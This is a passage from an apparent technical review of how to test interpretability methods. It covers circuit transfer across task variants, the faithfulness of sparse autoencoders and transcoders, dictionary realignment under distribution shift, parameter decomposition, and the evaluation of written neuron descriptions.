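They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This threshold is hard for small circuits to meet. When they compared search settings on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections. Two circuits with seven connections each, six of them shared, have an overlap of 6/8 = 0.75, so one differing connection is enough to put a pair below the threshold. These circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability may be weak evidence about circuits that work.

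### Different circuits for the same computation

Low overlap matters less if the circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers changed only how common the words were, using four bands of word frequency and a mixture of all four. They drew three samples for each and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

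The models seem at first to process rare and common words differently. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest). Circuits also transferred better from rarer words to more common ones than the reverse. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, but circuits for more common words got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right.

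To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared. They then added the connections found in only one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band itself and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain carried over. In the smallest model, 81% carried over.

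Repeated searches within one band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, yet the circuits performed about equally well on one another's test prompts. The researchers also took the internal signal from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time.

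To check whether these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which a cue at the start indicates whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of them, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on one rule, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help on the other.

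Comparing lists of connections exaggerates the differences between circuits, which is some reason to describe mechanisms at a coarser level than single connections. But coarser evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete, which hides the fact that several different sets of connections could supply what is missing. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if at least one of them belongs to the circuit. Scored this way, the connections shared by all five conditions were 22 to 85 points more accurate than when the researchers kept only those connections. It seems best to run circuits with exactly the connections they contain, and to compare them by what they do.

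The study tests a fairly mild change in one family of models, although a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer. ACDC keeps or deletes a connection at all word positions at once, so the tests could miss a difference in which positions the model uses it at.

None of this contradicts Rai and colleagues' main result, which rests on failed transfer as well as low overlap. But it is another reason to be cautious about one-way transfers. In the copying task, the circuits for rarer words probably transferred better because they were larger. Rai and colleagues avoided that problem by giving all circuits the same share of connections. However, they found only one circuit per variant, so their noise floor doesn't include random variation between searches.

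### A protocol for testing a circuit

A good set of variants starts with changes that keep the task the same, such as different names, paraphrases, longer lists and a different position for the item in question. Each variant should change one thing, so that a failure is easier to explain. Researchers should then add prompts on which the proposed algorithm would fail, as Nainani and colleagues did, because ordinary variants may never expose a wrong account of what the components do.

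The model has to perform the task reliably on every variant. Its score also has to differ clearly from that of the fully ablated network, because the faithfulness formula divides by this difference. Rai and colleagues had to drop one pair because these scores were almost equal on one variant, which produced a noise floor of about 122 points.

To set the noise floor, researchers should repeat the search as well as the test. For variants A and B of a task, they can find several circuits of equal size on fresh samples of each variant, then run all of them on the same held-out prompts from B. Suppose the circuits found on B score 0.90, 0.84 and 0.93, and those found on A score 0.81, 0.86 and 0.78. The averages differ by about 7 points, more than Rai and colleagues' typical noise floor, but the two ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the circuits found on A fail on B.

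Three circuits per variant is a bare minimum. If variants A and B don't really differ, all three circuits from A will score below all three from B one time in 20 by chance. With five of each, the chance is 1 in 252. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least five searches for models with a billion parameters or more. This can take a lot of compute, since the paper's 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten hours each.

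**How to read a one-way transfer.** Before concluding that one variant's mechanism includes the other's, researchers should rule out simpler explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The circuit that fails is a poor one | Look at its score on its own variant, and search again with more prompts |
| The circuit that transfers is larger | Compare circuits of equal size, at several sizes |
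| The successful transfer is an overshoot | Count scores above 1 as errors, and compare circuit and model on each prompt |
| One variant needs extra components | Add that variant's extra connections to the shared ones, and measure the gain on both variants |

If the extra connections help only on the variant they came from, the model probably uses something additional on that variant. If they help equally on both variants, the difference between the circuits more likely comes from the search. The same check is useful when neither circuit transfers.

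Even if the circuit found on each variant also works on the other, the model may use more than one mechanism. If both variants contain the same mix of two mechanisms, each search can return a circuit that combines them, and both circuits will pass. Grouping the prompts by their individual connection scores may reveal the mix, and testing each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts shows whether the division matters.

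## Test learned features and replacement models

The circuits discussed so far consist of a network's own neurons, attention heads and connections. They are hard to interpret because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the first one's signals in units that are easier to interpret. They fit this second network to a sample too, so it can match the sample and fail elsewhere.

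### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

At each word of a text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the list as a weighted sum of directions from a much larger dictionary:

h ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₖwₖ + b

Here h is the list of activations, w₁ to wₖ are the directions, z₁ to zₖ are their strengths and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths from h, and a decoder holds the directions, which form a dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of h and limits how many strengths are above zero at once. A dictionary for GPT-2 small might have 24,576 directions, with only a small number active on any one word. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

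A transcoder has the same form, but it takes a layer's input and predicts that layer's output. The layer is usually an MLP, which processes each word position separately. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder gives a replacement model, in which researchers can trace how one feature activates another.

Olah says that SAEs model representation, while transcoders model computation. In his view, a poor SAE may make activations harder to understand, but it won't mislead anyone about what they contain. A transcoder, however, can accurately predict a layer's output using a different computation, which may give different results on unfamiliar inputs. He adds that this problem is limited because each transcoder has to match the real network after a single step. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

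Transcoders can find more accurate features than SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both methods on a network whose true features were known. The transcoder's decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is probably because an SAE receives its own target as input, so it can reconstruct the target with features that the network doesn't use. Transcoders still carry more risk because people use them to support stronger claims.

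Replacement models can also look more accurate than they are. To study one prompt, researchers usually keep the original model's attention patterns and add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders got wrong. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt only because of the corrections. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a replacement model without the original's attention patterns or the corrections predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of the prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text.

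*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows how the corrections can hide a failure. The researchers edited a single fact in a language model and kept using the transcoder trained before the edit. They tracked the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output runs through features rather than corrections. On prompts about the edited fact, this score fell by about 0.3, while completeness, a more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model didn't restore the replacement score. A developer who updates a model should retest its transcoders on the behavior the update changed, because an average over ordinary text could easily miss the damage.

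### A transcoder that memorises one data point

Olah uses a layer that applies his two-unit absolute-value network to each entry in a list of numbers. In the training data, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists finds the right features, one for the positive side of each entry and one for the negative side.

Olah then adds many copies of one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). In one experiment they make up 5% of the data. The transcoder now develops an extra feature that contributes

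p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

to the output. The product p·x is the sum of the first three entries of x. If λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature contributes exactly p when the input is p, and nothing when the first three entries sum to 2 or less. The ordinary features for those three entries shift so that they don't activate on p. The transcoder has memorised p, although the layer treats p like any other list.

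Such a feature forms only if the transcoder's training data repeats a data point and the training favours sparsity. The new feature lets the transcoder reproduce p with one active feature instead of three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the pressure towards sparsity, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

The memorising feature gives the right output at p, but its output changes incorrectly when p changes slightly. If the first entry of p drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three entries. The memorising feature (with λ = 1 and b = 2) returns 0.9 for all three, because it depends only on their sum.

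A table of these responses, with one row for each output and one column for each input, is called a Jacobian. For the first three entries at p, the Jacobians are

| | Real layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the training:

penalty = ‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²

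This is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, which is 6 here. Computing whole Jacobians for a large layer would be extremely expensive, so Olah estimates the penalty with random vectors v:

penalty = average over v of K × ‖J(layer)v − J(transcoder)v‖²

where K is a scaling constant. Suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so that K = 1. In the example, the squared length is 12 if all three entries have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 3 + 3 = 6, as it should be. Each random vector requires only the response to a change in one direction, which is cheap to compute.

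With the penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, though the features for the first three entries remained slightly off. Olah warns that a transcoder might keep the penalty low without learning the right mechanism, by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in real networks, where one feature is often spread over several neurons that also help to represent other things. The Jacobian then contains many small responses that belong to those other things, and an explanation should leave them out. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

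*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the Jacobians of MLPs and their transcoders in real language models. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of that came from features that nearly copy a single neuron. These features alone reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

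Copies of neurons have an advantage in this test because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. The low score of the other features could also partly reflect the small responses that Olah wants to leave out. But Shabalin and Piotrowski also have evidence from a replacement model, which they built from the original neurons by keeping only the most active ones at each word and adding a small trained correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's, by KL divergence, than the transcoder version's were, even though it reconstructed the MLPs' outputs much less accurately. So part of a transcoder's gain in reconstruction accuracy has little to do with the model's behaviour.

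Transcoders represented narrow concepts better than neurons did. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to a text with that phrase, while the best neuron did so for almost none. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the original model represents such concepts as separate features.

### A two-step computation described as one step

An ordinary transcoder writes to one layer. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. This lets researchers represent a feature once when several layers in a row strengthen it, and it makes circuits much smaller. It also makes it possible to skip a step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this on a network built by hand to compute

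(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One neuron in the second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If only one pair differs, the sum inside the last ReLU is zero, so i is 0.

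The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every activation perfectly. The ordinary transcoders learned the two steps, but the cross-layer transcoder learned a lookup table, with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each activated on one of the four inputs for which the function is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

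No further test on inputs of 1 and −1 could reveal the mistake, because the sample already contained all of them, but other numbers might. For a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network returns 2, but training did not determine what the lookup table returns. Cutting the link between the network's two layers also reveals the mistake, because it stops the network from getting the right answer, whereas the lookup table implies that the second layer uses nothing from the first. So even someone who thinks faithfulness is only about correct predictions has a reason to reject the lookup table.

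The study attributes this to the sparsity penalty. Some versions count only active features, so a feature that is already active can write to more layers without increasing the penalty. Other versions also penalize the size of what a feature writes, but they measure all the layers together, as one long vector. The penalty for one feature writing equally strongly to four layers is then √4 = 2 times the penalty for writing to one, whereas the penalty for four separate features would be 4 times as large. One proposed fix is to penalize each layer separately.

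The toy model shows that a shortcut is possible, but it illustrates this incentive less well. Five features that copied the five neurons would also be perfect, and an average of only 1.25 would be active per input, compared with about two for the lookup table. The number of active features therefore doesn't explain why training ended at the lookup table.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced which features contributed to the predicted word. Nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, whereas every layer contributed about equally when they used ordinary transcoders.

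The two tools also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer transcoder suggested pure memorisation. The ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for the word "sell". Weakening the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence that the model can't have memorised. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features.

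The made-up licence is good evidence that the verb features matter outside the memorised text, but weaker evidence that they matter in the real licence, where the model might still rely mostly on memory. The study acknowledges that the cross-layer transcoder could be right in this case, because nobody knows the true computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found preliminary evidence in two other cross-layer transcoders that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in the original model.

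### Features depend on the training run and the data

Training an SAE more than once can show which of its features depend on the random starting point. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs that differed only in that starting point and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. Sometimes a group of unstable features covered the same set of directions in every run but divided it up differently each time.

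Enlarging the dictionary doesn't make most features reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased the size of a transcoder from about 32,000 to a million features, the number that reappeared in a second run rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. More training data helps, but a good fidelity score doesn't show that there was enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs reach good scores with fairly little data but need much more before their features become reproducible.

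*FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that SAEs trained on text unlike what the model has learned pick up quirks of the dataset, which the paper calls fake features. It proposes training the SAE on text the model generated. This avoids an unsuitable outside dataset, but what a model writes unprompted can differ from what its users send it, so the SAE still needs testing on users' inputs.

Researchers often test features with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. An SAE probe uses feature strengths as its inputs, whereas an ordinary linear probe uses the raw activations. If the features were the model's real concepts, SAE probes should stay accurate on new kinds of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from a given text. On the data used to select them, the best features were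 right about 80% of the time and linear probes about 90%. Results varied widely on other datasets. A few of the top features matched the linear probe on some of these, but a researcher who saw only the first dataset wouldn't know which features would.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why SAE probes lose accuracy on shifted data. One possibility was that the probes relied on features with only an accidental connection to the property being probed. The researchers had a language model read the features' descriptions and pick out the suspicious ones, but removing these recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. They concluded that the main problem was the features themselves, which stopped responding to the same concept when the data changed. A feature with a convincing description can therefore still fail on shifted data.

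*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) offers one explanation, that an SAE's encoder is a fixed formula tuned to the combinations of variables in its training data. The paper's toy example has three hidden variables, with at most two active at once, and the test data contain a pair that didn't occur together in training. Even an SAE trained with the right answers failed on the new pair. Sparse coding, an older method that runs a new search for the best few features on each input, recovered all three variables. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more variables than dimensions, so returning to raw activations isn't a complete solution either.

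The results from vision models are more mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features were more accurate on out-of-distribution images than classifiers built on the original activations, except in ResNet, an older type of network. The researchers suspect that training the SAEs on ImageNet photographs made the classes easier to learn. If so, the gain came from extra training and doesn't show that the features are faithful. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that SAE features lost information even without a distribution shift. On ten classes of photographs, a linear classifier scored 0.998 with the original activations (1 is perfect), while the best combination of SAE features scored 0.897. The comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, which had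 more help from the labels. The paper also warns that a feature that doesn't activate on unfamiliar images may look precise while missing many familiar examples of its concept.

### Realigning a dictionary after a shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric cause for such failures. A model's activations concentrate in a few directions, which change when the model receives new kinds of input. A dictionary fitted to the old directions is then partly misaligned with the new ones.

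To make this precise, they take the second-moment matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over many inputs. Its top r eigenvectors are the r perpendicular directions that contain the most energy (squared activation), and together they span the active subspace. The r strongest directions of the decoder span the dictionary's subspace. Each subspace has a projection matrix Π, which keeps the part of a signal inside the subspace and removes the rest. Lim and colleagues define

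faithfulness gap: Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(dictionary)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If r = 1 and the two directions are at an angle θ, then Δ = √2 × sin θ. In general, Δ lies between 0 and √(2r). Despite its name, the gap is a distance between two subspaces. It doesn't compare any outputs, so it isn't a generalisation gap.

They prove two bounds. The first limits how far the active subspace can turn:

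‖Π(new) − Π(old)‖ ≤ (2/γ(old)) × ‖M(new) − M(old)‖

Here γ(old) is the difference in energy between the weakest direction included in the old active subspace and the strongest direction left out. A small change in the activations can rotate the subspace only slightly, unless γ(old) is close to zero.

The second bound concerns the energy lost when the new activations are projected onto the dictionary's subspace. Some loss is unavoidable with only r directions. The excess over the best possible choice satisfies

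(γ(new)/2) × Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) × Δ²

where λ₁ and λ_d are the energies of the strongest and weakest directions of all. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with energies 4 and 1, and a one-dimensional dictionary points 30 degrees away from the stronger direction. Then Δ² = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and both sides of the bound give an excess loss of 0.75. Misalignment therefore always costs something, and the cost grows with the square of the gap.

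The realignment method leaves the encoder alone, so every input still activates the same features with the same strengths. It adjusts the decoder in two steps, using about 2,000 activations from the new source and no labels:

1. Rotate the dictionary onto the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that changes it least.
2. Refit the directions to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for leaving the new subspace and for moving far from the rotated dictionary.

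Both steps have exact formulas, so the update takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B once the settings are chosen. Retraining took about 39 minutes and 4 hours, respectively.

Lim and colleagues tested three shifts: web text newer than the model, company financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false statements. Their main score is a version of comprehensiveness. It takes the drop in the predicted word's logit when the 32 most important features are removed, and divides it by the size of the change when all the features are removed. For transcoders, the results were

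| Model and inputs | Faithfulness gap (at most 11.3) | Score of the unchanged transcoder | Score of the best alternative | Score after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, training source | 5.89 | 1.011 | – | 1.109 |
| GPT-2, newer web text | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, misleading prompts | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
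| Pythia, training source | 7.73 | 0.746 | – | 0.820 |
| Pythia, newer web text | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, financial filings | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, misleading prompts | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

The alternatives to realignment included retraining on the new data, adding a second dictionary for the errors of the first, and the FaithfulSAE remedy. Realignment scored higher than all of them for transcoders. For SAEs, it scored highest in five of six cases and slightly below retraining in the sixth (1.677 against 1.681). On a public SAE for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, tested only on the misleading prompts, realignment raised the score from 0.789 to 0.794.

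These results are less clear than they look, because the unchanged transcoder mostly didn't get worse under shift. GPT-2's gap rose from 5.89 to 9.79 on financial filings, but its score stayed about the same. Pythia's score was higher on all three shifts than on the training source. Only GPT-2's score on misleading prompts fell. Realignment also raised the scores on the training source, where there was no shift to correct.

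Part of the difficulty is that the score compares the network running on the dictionary's reconstruction with the same network after removing some of the features, without using the original model's output. A value above 1 means that removing 32 features lowers the logit more than removing all of them does, and it isn't obvious why a higher value is better. Lim and colleagues also report how much the reconstruction changes the model's cross-entropy, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. Realignment cut this change from 0.0473 to 0.0014 for the GPT-2 transcoder on misleading prompts, but only from 0.0278 to 0.0269 for Pythia on newer web text. The change in cross-entropy is closer to a fidelity score, but it still measures accuracy rather than agreement with the original model.

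Closing the gap isn't enough either. On GPT-2 with misleading prompts, the first step alone reduced the gap from 7.63 (of a maximum 8, with r = 32) to 0, but the main score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Both together gave a gap of 1.59 and a score of 0.96. For SAEs, the gap was already 9.8 to 10 out of a maximum of 11.3 on the training source, so a shift had little room to increase it. The geometry seems to explain part of the reconstruction error, but how well it predicts a loss of fidelity remains to be shown. A direct test would measure how often the replacement and original models predict the same word under each shift.

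### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders can go wrong because they replace a layer with a different kind of network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by dividing up the original network's weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + remainder

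Each part reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. Training keeps the remainder small. A helper network estimates how much each part matters at each word, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). Training pushes these values down so that few parts count as needed.

The main requirement is that the output stays the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is ablated, fully or partially. Removing all of them at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose a network has a single weight, 2, and somebody splits it into three parts, 2, 2 and −2, which add up to the right weight. They say the first part is needed only on input A, the second only on input B, and the third never. On input A, removing both unneeded parts leaves a weight of 2, so the output is correct. But removing only the third part leaves a weight of 4, so the output is twice what it should be.

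The same trick on a larger scale would give every training example its own part. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this would be another lookup table. Requiring every combination to work rules it out. The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on input A and another explains the output on input B, the two sets together should still work on both inputs.

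There are too many ways to remove the unneeded parts to try them all, so training uses random combinations and also searches for the most damaging ones. At each word, the search adjusts how much of each unneeded part to remove, following the gradient to increase the KL divergence from the original output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which 205 were needed for each word on average. The original model's cross-entropy on new text was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when they randomly ablated the unneeded parts, and to 2.94 when they kept only the needed parts. The original model had reached 2.94 after 12% of its training.

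Resistance to the worst combinations was limited. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of search but 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can still change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is desirable, since a thorough search can exploit tiny effects that hardly ever matter. They expect that much better resistance is possible, but they don't know how much is enough.

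### Running the same replacement in different ways

They compared their decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. For the same number of active parts or features, under each of three ways of counting them, the decomposition increased the cross-entropy less than ordinary or cross-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. But transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's output, while the decomposition learns to preserve the final output. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the decomposition no longer had a general advantage.

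The more interesting result came from changing how the replacements run. Each replaced layer can receive either the signals of the original model or the signals left by the earlier replacements, including their errors. If a transcoder really computes what its layer computes, the choice should make little difference. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy:

| Replacement | Tested on the original model's signals | Tested on signals with earlier errors |
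|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original model's signals | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on signals with earlier errors | About 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

An increase of 2.9 more than doubles the original cross-entropy of 2.71. The transcoders trained on signals with errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, so each depended on the others making the expected errors. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust. Each raised the cross-entropy by 0.13 to 0.19 when it was the only replacement, but all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99.

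This check needs no new text, so it is an easy way to find replacements that work only under the conditions they were trained in. It also favours the decomposition because, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain, the random and adversarial ablations in its training already cover conditions similar to both tests. Each transcoder was trained under only one condition. Training transcoders on a mixture of conditions would show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the variety of training conditions.

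Other comparisons were mixed. When the researchers made transcoders larger, features often split into several narrower ones. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for two decompositions of different sizes. But transcoders trained in the usual way were more reproducible. Across random starting points, their best-matching features had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with about 0.5 for the decomposition's reading and writing directions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case low reproducibility would not be a fault.

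Tests of the decomposition used one small language model and text from the same source as its training data. The decomposition passed a test under changed conditions inside the network, but it is still unknown whether it predicts the model's behaviour on unfamiliar text.

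## Test written descriptions of neurons, features and answers

Researchers usually give written labels to the parts of a network they study. A label such as "fires on dates" is easy to understand, but the evidence for it is often a handful of texts.

### How a description is made and scored

Language models now do most of this work, in three steps:

1. Run the target model on a large collection of texts and pick out those that activate the neuron or feature most strongly, often just ten.
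2. Show these texts to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description and some new texts to a second language model, the reader, and ask it to predict the activations. Compare its predictions with the real ones.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to test the descriptions. From each description, GPT-4 predicted how strongly each word in a text would activate the neuron, which researchers call simulation. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 reached at least 0.8. Two scoring methods that need less compute have since become common. In detection, a model reads the description and predicts only whether a text activates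 the neuron or feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a text are the ones that activate the neuron or feature.

The description depends on the collection used in step 1, because a different collection would have different top texts. The score depends on the texts in step 3, which seldom include the ones that would expose a wrong description. When OpenAI announced the method, it warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts, since they only describe a correlation.

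A description can be too broad or too narrow. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Two measures separate these mistakes:

- precision: of the texts that fit the description, the share that activate the unit
- recall: of the texts that activate the unit, the share that fit the description

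The broad description has high recall and low precision, and the narrow one has the reverse.

### One neuron, four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the choice of text collection can change what a neuron appears to respond to. They ran the language model BERT on about 625,000 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have seen a clear pattern and written a misleading description of the neuron.

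Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether a set contained random sentences or the top ones, meaning those that activated a neuron or direction most strongly. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. They also both found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets of top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences therefore isn't evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role.

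The patterns often changed with the source. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources, but that average seems to come from few neurons, since the 25 sets were spread over all of them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences within a region tend to share a topic. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they look alike whatever the direction represents. Annotators also contribute to the illusion, because some reported patterns almost three times as often as others.

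Some associations did hold across sources. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. In any single source, 23 to 30% of the word–neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four sources, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Comparing sources can therefore identify the stable associations as well as reject the others.

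### Testing descriptions that had scored well

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the best of the GPT-4 descriptions, sampling 300 that had scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fit the description.

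Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two and is high only when both are high, averaged 0.56. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

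The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original scores. This is weaker evidence against the original scores than it seems, because those were all between 0.8 and 1 for the 300 descriptions, which left little variation to correlate with. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, whereas the original score gives more weight to strong activations. But the descriptions clearly didn't predict when the neurons would activate.

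The original score missed this because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the mistake will almost never affect the score.

Huang and colleagues also used the interchange interventions described earlier to test whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. For example, if certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from a prompt about 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Other tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except on number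 tasks, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by their measured response to the relevant words had a far greater effect.

A description can fail this test and still be true, because "activates on dates" describes only when a neuron activates, not how it affects the rest of the network. As OpenAI points out, a neuron that activates on full stops could be helping the network predict a capital letter or count sentences. But people shouldn't choose which neurons to edit based on descriptions that fail the test.

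Vague wording is another problem. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and two careful readers could disagree about whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

### A worked example

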